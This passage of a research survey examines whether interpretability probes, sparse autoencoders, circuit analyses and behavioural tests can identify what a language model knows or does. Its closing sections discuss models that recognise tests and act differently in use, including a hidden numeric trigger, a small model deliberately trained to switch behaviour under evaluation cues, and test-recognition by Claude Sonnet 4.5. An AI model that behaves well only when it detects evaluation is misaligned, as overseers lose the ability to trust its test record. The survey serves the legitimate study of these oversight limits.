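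As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems don't show that training finds these probes, or that the probes used in practice can express them. Burns and colleagues used a linear probe, p = σ(θ·φ + b), where φ is the normalised activation. Normalisation subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" texts from the activation of each "yes" text, and does the same for the "no" texts, so that the probe can't just detect the word "yes". It also excludes the two of the 16 labellings that give every question the same answer. After the subtraction, θ·φ averages zero over each group, so b would have to be positive to give every "yes" text a high score and negative to give every "no" text a low one.

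A linear probe can approximate any of the other 14 labellings as closely as we like, provided the activations have no further linear dependence. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, this condition can hold for up to 2,049 questions. With many more questions, a linear probe can no longer fit arbitrary labellings, so this part of the problem is estimation error. But some ambiguity remains however many questions there are. The probe can return any property that the network represents along a direction, as long as the property's value reverses when the answer changes from "yes" to "no". Truth is one such property, and a character's opinion could be another.

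### Irrelevant words and other people's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by planting rival properties in the text. They compared contrast-consistent search on three language models with two standard methods that also need no labels. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most, and clustering sorts the differences into two groups. They fitted each method with 50 random seeds.

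In the first experiment, each question was whether a film review was positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. With Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, all three methods then classified the reviews no better than chance. The two standard methods instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy. Contrast-consistent search gave different results across runs that differed only in the probe's starting values, and in a substantial number of runs it separated the two words perfectly. Keeping only the best of ten runs, as Burns and colleagues did, would hide this variation.

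The second experiment replaced the irrelevant words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her randomly chosen verdict on the review. The methods mostly predicted Alice's verdict rather than the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned version of T5, this happened only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. A probe trained on correct labels still worked well, so the activations did contain the right answer.

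The experiment shows that the method can miss the truth, but not what the probes found instead. They may have found Alice's beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues warn of a simpler explanation, that the probes detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her verdict matches the one at the end of the prompt.

Their third experiment is closer to the worry about simulated beliefs. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt didn't give her answer to the final question. On texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, although they did well on other topics. But the two standard methods stayed accurate, and the instruction-tuned T5 was unaffected. A later team tried three other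 models and found high accuracy on all three, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the model.

Contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis also agreed more often than their accuracies would predict, although only the first uses the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. This supports the suspicion that what the methods find depends mostly on how prominent a feature is in the model's activations.

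### Removing distractors by normalising within clusters

It is odd that "Banana" can mislead the probe at all, since the word appears in both halves of a pair and the probe has to give the two halves opposite answers. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that the network represents combinations of properties. Suppose one coordinate of the activations has these values:

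| | "positive" | "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt ends in "Banana" | +1 | −1 |
| Prompt ends in "Shed" | −1 | +1 |

A probe that reads this coordinate gives confident, opposite answers to the two halves of every pair, and its answers reveal only which word was added. Subtracting the average over all the "positive" texts changes nothing, because that average is zero. But the average over the "positive" texts that end in "Banana" is +1, so subtracting it from those texts leaves zero. Subtracting each of the four groups' own average removes the misleading signal.

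Laurito and colleagues do this without being told what the distractor is. They average the two activations in each pair, which should cancel out anything about truth, and cluster the averages. Within each cluster, they normalise the "yes" and "no" texts separately. The table shows the resulting accuracy on Mistral-7B, an open language model.

| Test | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Within clusters | Probe trained on labels |
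|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Contrast-consistent search | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | Principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | Contrast-consistent search | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | Principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Plain instructions | Contrast-consistent search | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Instructions to avoid common myths | Contrast-consistent search | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
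| Same instructions, given to a "Professor Smith" | Contrast-consistent search | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

This is an improvement, and it also shows that probes don't always follow the distractor. On Mistral-7B, only a few of the ordinary probes followed Alice's opinion, while most were just inaccurate.

The last three rows involve no planted distractor, and normalising within clusters made no difference in them. Farquhar and colleagues had found a similar dependence on instructions in Chinchilla. They argued that a method that detects knowledge should give the same answers whether or not the prompt asks the model to be careful. That argument isn't conclusive, because the instructions might change what the model computes about an answer as well as which property is most prominent.

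Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a model's own knowledge from knowledge it attributes to someone else. The method removes only what the "yes" and "no" halves of a pair have in common. Whether an answer is true differs between the halves, and so does whether most people believe it, so the method preserves both. Burns had suggested that such properties would be few enough to list and check. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, since a model that predicts text from the internet would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

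### Models that know better than they answer

To test whether a probe tracks what a model knows or what it outputs, researchers need cases where the two differ. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created such cases in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. The resulting 96 models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make a systematic error when it contains the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob's rule is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so the model accepts 37 + 15 = 52 when the prompt contains Alice and 37 + 15 = 62 when it contains Bob.

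The researchers trained probes on labeled prompts with Alice. They point out that "the correct answer" and "what the model will output" fit these labels equally well. They then applied the probes to prompts with Bob, where the two differ, and measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe scores every false example above every true one.

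Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. In a harder test, the probes were trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones. A probe for Bob's answers scored 0.53 and a probe for Alice's scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between them. This is the best evidence so far that a probe can recover information a model represents but doesn't output.

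The result depends on the layer, since probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore use the earliest layer where a probe performs nearly as well as at its best layer, when tested on the kind of data it was trained on. This rule requires no labels from Bob's prompts, but they proposed it after seeing that middle layers worked better. Applying it to a new model assumes that the same pattern holds there.

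Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on everything, including Bob's prompts. A likely reason is that the correct answer and the model's output are both consistent labellings of the combined data, and the loss does not favour the correct answer. The method also did worse when the wording varied. On Mistral-7B, when trained on Alice's easy questions, it recovered 67% of the gap with a single prompt template and none with a mixture of at least ten.

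Probes trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts also didn't switch to the model's output when the name changed to Alice. The activations therefore seem to carry something like Bob's answer even when the model answers correctly, and the labels determine which of the two answers a probe finds. The experiment can show whether a probe tracks the model's knowledge or its output, but not whether it tracks knowledge or human belief, because the labels were correct even for the hard questions and no one in the experiment had been fooled.

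### Is there one direction for truth?

If models represented truth along a single direction, a probe fitted to simple statements would work on all others. Negation is a basic test of this. A probe fitted to statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" could be tracking whether the statement is true or whether the two names belong together, since both predict the same labels. The two explanations predict opposite labels for "The city of Paris is not in France".

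Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes carried over on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They concluded that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which shows only that a probe did better than guessing. As a control, they gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights. Probes then scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on one topic, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes weren't creating the distinction by themselves.

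Bao and colleagues chose one layer for each model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined every layer in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* and found that the choice matters a great deal. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on statements about cities was almost perfect on similar statements. But on the negated statements its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it consistently classified true statements as false. A researcher who tested only affirmative statements would have no reason to suspect this. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both forms well.

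They explain the change by measuring two directions. One separates true from false in affirmative statements and reverses under negation, and the other separates them in both affirmative and negated statements. At layer 7, the first accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the second for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the second accounted for more. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 or 13 for the 8-billion-parameter models, so some of the inconsistency they attribute to less capable models may come from the choice of layer.

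The directions also depended on the kind of statement. Those for simple facts appeared early in the network, while those for arithmetic, and for counting how many listed cities are in a given country, appeared much later. Probes also generalised less well when statements took more steps to check. Asking the model to judge whether the statement was correct changed the directions, and could help probes carry over to other factual tasks. So a probe for truth may work well on recalled facts but fail on a conclusion the model has to work out, such as whether a long plan will succeed.

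### What labels can and can't settle

Correct labels remove much of the ambiguity in contrast-consistent search. They show which of the probe's two groups is the true one, and they exclude any property unrelated to truth, such as the presence of "Banana". They can also rule out a known rival if researchers include cases where the rival answer differs from the correct label, such as negated statements for "these names belong together" and Bob's prompts for "what the model will output".

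The human simulator is harder to rule out in this way, because it differs from the direct translator only where people are wrong. Researchers can use mistakes that people have since corrected, but a reporter that simulates people today will get those right. Other ways of reading the model have the same problem. *Split Personality Training* (2026) replaces the external probe with a second persona, trained inside the model to reveal what the model knows, but this persona could also learn to report what its trainers would believe.

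Labels for what is true also aren't labels for what a model knows. Suppose a model has learned from its training text that a bridge opened in 1931, when it opened in 1932. A perfect report of what the model knows would give 1931, but a test against the facts would count this as an error. *MechELK* (2026), a method for eliciting knowledge, uses such a test, measuring the share of its answers that match the truth. The difference hardly matters on questions the model gets right, but an auditor who wants to know whether a model is lying needs to know what it has registered as true, even when it is mistaken. Farquhar and colleagues note that nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling that.

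## Tests where the right answer is known or where there is nothing to find

Nobody can list all the information a language model encodes or all the features it uses. Researchers can instead test a method on a system whose contents they know. In a planted-answer test, they build data or a network from parts they have chosen, then check whether the method recovers those parts. In a null test, they remove whatever the method is meant to find, for example by giving a network random weights, and check whether the method still appears to find it.

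The program that assumes the two parts of a sealed device are equally strong fails a planted-answer test, because it reports 2.45 for each part of a device built with strengths 2 and 3. It also fails a null test, because it still reports two parts of strength 2.45 when a single part of strength 6 replaces them. Repeated fitting would reveal neither error. Planted answers can therefore test structural identifiability, although a method may also give a wrong answer because its training went badly.

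### Recovering 3,200 planted features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations with 100 coordinates. Each activation was a weighted sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random ones. They then trained sparse autoencoders with 3,200 dictionary entries, about 20 of which were active at a time. This matched the size and sparsity of the data, which nobody can guarantee with a real model. They counted a direction as recovered if a dictionary entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

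| Design | Recovered when all features are equally common | Recovered when some are much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

Unlike TopK, BatchTopK fixes the number of active entries only on average over a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry. Matryoshka trains the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest, in addition to training the full dictionary.

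Explained variance, the usual measure of fit, gave little sign of these failures. It is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructions capture. With equally common features, the three failing designs had an explained variance of about 0.67, which researchers would normally consider reasonably good. With unequal frequencies, all four designs reached about 0.71, although TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others.

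In the unequal case, the most common feature was active in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Nearly all the features the autoencoders recovered were common ones. In this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity and the most common 43% for about 99%, so an autoencoder loses very little accuracy by ignoring the other 57%.

### Ambiguous data, poor training or the wrong objective

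The failures with equally common features don't seem to come from ambiguous data. TopK found almost every feature, so the data contained enough information to find them. The classical condition for unique codes also holds, because any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent. The spark of the true dictionary is therefore 101, so no activation has two exact codes with 50 or fewer active entries. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK succeeds because its stricter limit on active entries allows fewer alternative dictionaries.

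These autoencoders have difficulty partly because they compute each weight in a single step, from the dot product of the activation with an encoder vector. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1, so 20 active features add noise of about 0.1 × √20 ≈ 0.45 to each dot product. A feature that is present adds about 1, but about 40 of the 3,180 absent features will look as strong as a typical present one by chance. Even an autoencoder with a perfect dictionary would therefore often pick the wrong entries. This misspecification probably explains why TopK reached an explained variance of only 0.71 after recovering the features behind nearly all the activity.

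Starting training from the true dictionary would show more about why the other runs failed. If the dictionary stayed the same and fitted better than those from the failed runs, those runs must have been stuck in worse solutions. If training moved away from it, the training objective must favour a wrong answer, and better optimisation wouldn't help.

An objective can favour a wrong answer when the dictionary is too small. Suppose the feature d₁ = (1, 0) is always active and d₂ = (0, 1) is active half the time, so the activations are (1, 0) and (1, 1) equally often. With only one dictionary entry, choosing d₁ gives an average squared error of 0.5. The best entry is a mixture, (0.85, 0.53), with an error of 0.19. Every perfectly trained run would return this mixture, up to sign, so it is statistically identifiable. But it matches neither feature, and more data wouldn't change it.

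*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger test with this kind of shortage. Its artificial activations combine 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many features belong to trees, so a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. The recommended autoencoder has just 4,096 entries.

None of the designs tested recovered the features perfectly. Each dictionary entry was scored as a detector for the feature it matched best, using F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of the feature's appearances that it detects. The best design averaged about 0.88 out of 1. Ordinary classifiers trained with correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

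Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the designs and their training are the bottleneck, since the features are directions in these data. The gap between 0.88 and 0.974 doesn't establish this by itself, because the classifiers were trained with labels, which would resolve an ambiguity in unlabelled data. The classifiers' success shows that the activations contain the features, but not that an unsupervised method could identify them.

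Their results for matching pursuit are more informative. This design has a more powerful encoder, which picks dictionary entries one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved while its recovery got worse, which suggests that the problem lies in the objective rather than in failed optimisation.

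The ranking of designs isn't settled either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka recovered features best, but they didn't test ordinary TopK. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and found that TopK did best and Matryoshka did worst. With 100 active entries, the average similarity between true and learned features was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. The two teams used different settings and different measures of similarity, so success on planted features may depend on details that have no known counterpart in a real model.

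### Random parts in autoencoders for a real model

For real models, researchers have to rely on indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether partly random autoencoders would also pass them. They trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B and prevented some parts from learning freely. The table gives the results for BatchTopK.

| Version | Explained variance | Predicting a concept from one feature | Editing one fact without changing others |
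|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary stays within a cosine of 0.8 of its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Dictionary fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the concept test, a classifier uses one feature to predict a property such as the language of a text, and guessing would score 0.50. In the editing test, researchers transfer feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check that the model places Paris in Japan but still says its people speak French. In the interpretability test, one language model describes a feature based on texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. The fully trained version scored 0.90, and the version with the partly restricted dictionary scored about 0.87.

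The partly random versions are less random than they might seem. A dictionary entry with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is the start and u is any direction at right angles to it. Each entry can therefore have a cosine of about 0.6 with a direction chosen by training, whereas unrelated directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the allowed region is extremely unlikely to contain any particular feature's direction, which rules out an exact match but not substantial learning. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the possible cosine from 0.6 to about 0.3. The editing score fell only to 0.68, and the concept score to 0.64.

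Each version also has parts that can learn. When the researchers fixed the dictionary, the encoder still learned when each feature should be active, and the concept and interpretability tests measure only that. Fixing the encoder is therefore a stricter control for these two tests. With the encoder fixed, about 30% of the features still scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing would score 0.5. But the activations come from a trained model, so even a random direction can respond to a real pattern in them.

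The abstract compares the trained autoencoder with whichever partly random version did best on each test, but no single version matched the trained autoencoder on every test. Across three sets of activations from two models, training gave a statistically significant advantage in 41 of 60 comparisons on the concept and editing tests. Training helps, but these tests often show only a small difference between a trained dictionary and a mostly random one, so good scores are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. TopK's partly random versions also came close to its trained one. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

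*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) helps explain the small differences. Chanin applied artificial versions of several tests to 35 autoencoders trained on planted features, so their true quality was known. The concept test ranked them fairly well but did not distinguish between the better ones. With 16 features available to the classifier, nearly every autoencoder predicted single features with over 99% accuracy, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

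The concept test is also noisy. Chanin ran it repeatedly on one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B and found that two single-run scores based on one feature must differ by about 0.035 to be reliably different. The trained autoencoder scored 0.72 and the one with a random dictionary scored 0.69, which is a smaller gap than that. For the interpretability test the threshold is about 0.016, so the difference between 0.90 and 0.87 is probably real.

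Another common test trains a classifier on data where two concepts always occur together, then measures how well removing features linked to the unwanted concept corrects the resulting bias. A perfect autoencoder, which Chanin built from the true features, scored lower on this test than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test removed 50 or more features, better autoencoders tended to get worse scores, so a developer who used it to choose between designs could pick a worse one. Chanin couldn't check the interpretability and editing tests in this way because they require real language, so the evidence about those comes mainly from comparisons with random versions.

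### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

For very small networks, researchers can count how many explanations pass the field's tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They applied two common strategies for explaining the network.

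The first strategy looks for a circuit and then interprets it. The researchers tried every possible circuit, kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate. A two-neuron example shows how one circuit can have several readings:

| Inputs | Neuron h₁ | Neuron h₂ | Output 10(h₁ − h₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 |
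| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If we count h₁ as "on" above 0.2, it is on when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. If we count it as on only above 0.7, it is on when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. We can read h₂ in the same two ways. XOR is true when OR is true and AND is false, so we can call h₁ the OR gate and h₂ the AND gate, or the reverse. Both explanations give the right output for every input.

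The second strategy is to start with an algorithm, look for places in the network that could hold its intermediate values, and test each candidate with interchange interventions, which copy part of the network's activity from one run into another. For example, suppose we copy h₁ from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1). If h₁ is the OR gate, the output should stay 1, because OR is true in both runs. If h₁ is the AND gate, the copy makes AND true, and the output should be 0. The actual output is 10 × (1 − 0.3) = 7, which counts as 1, so the test rules out the reading of h₁ as the AND gate.

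Interchange interventions didn't rule out enough candidate algorithms for the trained network. Méloux and colleagues tested two of the many possible algorithms for XOR, and both passed perfectly at several places in the network.

| What they counted | Number that passed |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Readings of each circuit as logic gates | 536 on average, 45,543 in total |
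| Algorithms that match under interchange interventions | Both of the two tested |
| Ways of locating those algorithms in the network | 159 |

These totals overstate the number of different accounts of how the network works. Adding an unneeded neuron to a working circuit can create another working circuit, and the researchers count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. But even two different algorithms would leave open which one the network uses, and choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the explanations to one.

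As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. The figures for the first strategy are underestimates, because the researchers skipped circuits that used most of the network. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the second.

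Interchange interventions are even weaker evidence that a network implements an algorithm when researchers can freely choose the alignment map, which translates between activations and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found that sufficiently flexible maps can align algorithms even with random networks. A random layer usually gives different inputs different activations, so a flexible map can recover the inputs from an activation, compute whatever the algorithm requires, and produce a new activation that leads to the right output. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

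### Comparing trained networks with random ones

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a simple safeguard against such results. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random networks rarely match the trained one. With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

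The paper applies this test to probes. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing would. But none of them did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

In a third example, researchers can predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations. This does not by itself show that the model has built a map of the world, because the word vectors account for about 45% of the variation in location before any layer has processed them, and about 38% after passing through random layers. The trained layers do somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference is clear by the last layers.

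Probes do well on random layers because these layers pass on much of the information already in the words. Even with random weights, a review that contains "excellent" produces different activations from one that contains "dreadful". A probe that beats guessing therefore shows that the information is present, while one that does better than probes on random copies of the network shows that training has made the information easier to read. Beating guessing may be enough for an auditor who only wants to detect a concept, but claiming that the network computes the concept requires at least the comparison with random copies. Researchers can also randomise only some layers to get a better idea of where the computation happens.

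This test can't make an explanation unique. Both readings of h₁ and h₂ reproduce XOR perfectly, which few random networks would allow, so both would probably pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of the remaining ambiguity. An explanation is underspecified when researchers allow so many kinds of explanation that several fit, as with flexible alignment maps. Behaviour is overdetermined when the network has several parts that could each produce it, like two nodes that both copy the input.

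Researchers can reduce underspecification by restricting which explanations they accept, for example by allowing only simple alignment maps, but overdetermination calls for more varied interventions. Choosing the smallest circuit would only hide the second copy, and a harmful behaviour might continue after someone removed that circuit to stop it. The paper cites evidence that this happens in language models, where other components can compensate after researchers remove an important one.

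### Different circuits with one mechanism

Two different circuits found in a network can reflect the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Given a sequence like A B C D … A B C, the model has to continue with D. The researchers extracted circuits at several levels of word frequency, from common to rare, three times for each condition, which gave 75 circuits.

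The extraction method starts with every connection in the network and deletes those whose removal barely changes the output. If either of two connections is enough, it can delete one but must then keep the other, so small differences in the data can determine which one it keeps. The circuits for common and rare words differed, and those for rarer words tended to be larger. But circuits extracted repeatedly with words of similar frequency also differed, so a difference between circuits alone doesn't show that the model copies rare words in a special way.

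Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested each circuit on words from the other conditions. The connections specific to one condition also helped in the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions showed that the model's internal representations of common and rare words could replace one another.

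This is good evidence that the circuits share a mechanism. If they had split evenly between two separate routes, the connections shared by most conditions would have included neither route and performed poorly. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the same tests distinguished the rules. On the copying task, though, the tests could have missed specialised connections that improved accuracy by less than about one to three percentage points. They also couldn't detect differences within a single component.

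The way researchers test a circuit can hide how much circuits differ. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, including those the extraction method removed. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Bayat Makou and colleagues' results also suggest a milder interpretation of the counts for tiny networks, because many of the 85 XOR circuits may be versions of the same mechanism with different optional parts. If so, the mechanism could be close to identifiable even though the exact set of connections isn't, and researchers could report the connections that recur across extractions. But connections may recur partly because the extraction method is biased toward them, and Bayat Makou and colleagues used only one method for their main results.

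It is hard to predict from tiny networks how many explanations a large model would have. Larger networks have more places to put an algorithm, which increases the number, but they also have to do more things at once, which may reduce it. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates instead of one, they found fewer explanations per network, though there was no clear further drop beyond four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. This shows that the problem persists with more realistic data, but those layers had only three neurons each, so the result is weak evidence about large layers.

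The Pythia experiments are better evidence on scale, because repeated extractions gave different circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Today's leading models are far larger and do much more than copy. The experiments also do not show how many algorithms fit the shared connections. Each circuit in the XOR network had hundreds of possible interpretations, and nobody can list all the interpretations of a circuit in a language model.

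## What good behaviour in tests and in use can establish

Nobody can list every circuit in a leading AI model, so a developer deciding whether to release one relies heavily on how it behaves. The claim that the model is aligned covers every situation it might encounter, but is inferred from the situations people have observed. Several accounts of how the model would behave in other situations can fit all of those observations, just as several reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

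### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* with the early weeks of an epidemic. Suppose each infected person infects 0.2 others a day and 10% of infected people recover each day. Cases then grow by about 10% a day. They grow just as fast if each person infects 0.5 others and 40% recover. The early case counts are nearly the same in both scenarios, but in the standard model about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first scenario and about 2% in the second.

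They found the same problem in trained networks. Networks that detected eye disease and differed only in their random seeds were about equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues found that an agent can stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal. They rewarded agents in a video game for collecting a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned the same reward in every training level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agents miss it much less often. Even this failure didn't show exactly what the agents had learned,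 since "keep moving right" would also take them to the end.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues argue in *Lessons from Identifiability for Understanding Large Language Models* (2024) that language models with the same test loss can behave in markedly different ways. Suppose every training text is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. Two models could predict these texts perfectly but continue the prompt "bba" differently. One might add an "a" to balance the letters, while the other adds a "b". No training text starts this way, so neither answer affects the loss. Reizinger and colleagues extend the argument to how well a model learns from examples in its prompt and how easily further training changes it. They suggest that inductive biases, the tendencies of a training method to favour some solutions over others, determine these properties.

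### What finite testing leaves open

Santos-Grueiro turns this into a theorem about alignment. A hypothesis about a model gives the probability of each action, given the history of interaction and any other information the model has, such as a cue that it is being tested. The hypothesis is verifiable if no other hypothesis is behaviourally equivalent to it under the test.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

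- The test covers only finitely many histories.
- The hypotheses include some in which behaviour depends on a cue correlated with testing.
- Two hypotheses agree on everything the test covers and differ elsewhere.

No analysis of the test records can distinguish those two hypotheses, because both give every record the same probability. That probability is the product of the evaluator's and the model's probabilities at each step, which are the same under both hypotheses.

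The proof relies almost entirely on the third assumption and never uses the second. Finite testing cannot identify whether a model is aligned unless something else constrains its behaviour in untested situations. For example, a model might follow its rules except when a conversation contains a particular 12-digit number. A million tests, each with a different number, would have a one-in-a-million chance of including it. But such a model would also almost never misbehave in use, unless someone knew the number.

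Cues that distinguish tests from real tasks matter because a model that responds to them can fail often in use without failing in tests. Suppose a model fails on a fraction f of real tasks, and the tests are a random sample of those tasks. It passes all n tests with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 0.03%, it has only a 5% chance of passing 10,000 tests, so a perfect score is good evidence that the failure rate is below 0.03%. But if the model can recognise the tests, it could pass all 10,000 and fail on every real task.

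Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has visible guardrails in every test but only half the time in use. One agent is always careful, while another takes a dangerous shortcut when it sees too few guardrails. Across 100,000 runs of each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time in the tests and 0.024% in use, while the other failed 0.008% of the time in the tests and 48% in use. More tests with guardrails would not have told the agents apart, but two tests without them almost certainly would have, since the second agent fails about 97% of the time when they are missing. This is harder to do with a real model because testers have to know which cue to remove.

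Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to behave one way when told it was being evaluated and another way otherwise. The model did this perfectly on new prompts, but when the cues were reworded it chose the intended behaviour only 16% of the time. Santos-Grueiro concludes that a preference for simple solutions doesn't rule out such models. That is true when training explicitly rewards the switch, as it did here, but the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce one. An evaluator could have exposed this particular switch by varying the wording, which is somewhat encouraging.

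### Making tests resemble use

If a model can't distinguish tests from use, it can't behave differently in them. Santos-Grueiro makes this precise with the bound

V ≤ √(2I).

V is the largest difference between the probability of any behaviour in tests and its probability in use. I is the mutual information, in nats, between what the model observes and whether it is being tested. I is zero if the observations carry no information about whether the model is being tested, and about 0.69 if they always reveal it.

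The harder it is to tell tests from real tasks, the less a model's behaviour can differ between them. If the best possible detector, shown an equal mix of the two, identifies them correctly with probability q, then the frequency of any behaviour can differ between them by at most 2q − 1. With 55% accuracy, the limit is 10 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of at most one in 10,000, the accuracy would have to be no higher than 50.005%.

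The detector has to use everything the model can observe, including the task itself. People's failure to spot a test is therefore weak evidence that a model can't, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. Developers can make ordinary tests more realistic by reusing real requests. But they have no real requests to reuse for situations that have not yet occurred, such as a real opportunity to disable a company's monitoring, and these matter most for catastrophic risk.

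Training can also weaken the evidence from tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. If so, a high score would be evidence of how the model behaves on benchmarks, but much weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

### One good record, three explanations

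Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues separately in its *Risk Report* (2026) against the possibility that misalignment pervades a model's behaviour and the possibility that it appears only in some contexts. This division is useful because tests are much more likely to reveal the pervasive kind. The case against pervasive misalignment draws on test behaviour, experience with earlier models, and how Anthropic trained the current ones. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often, and may be better at acting covertly, than it believes.

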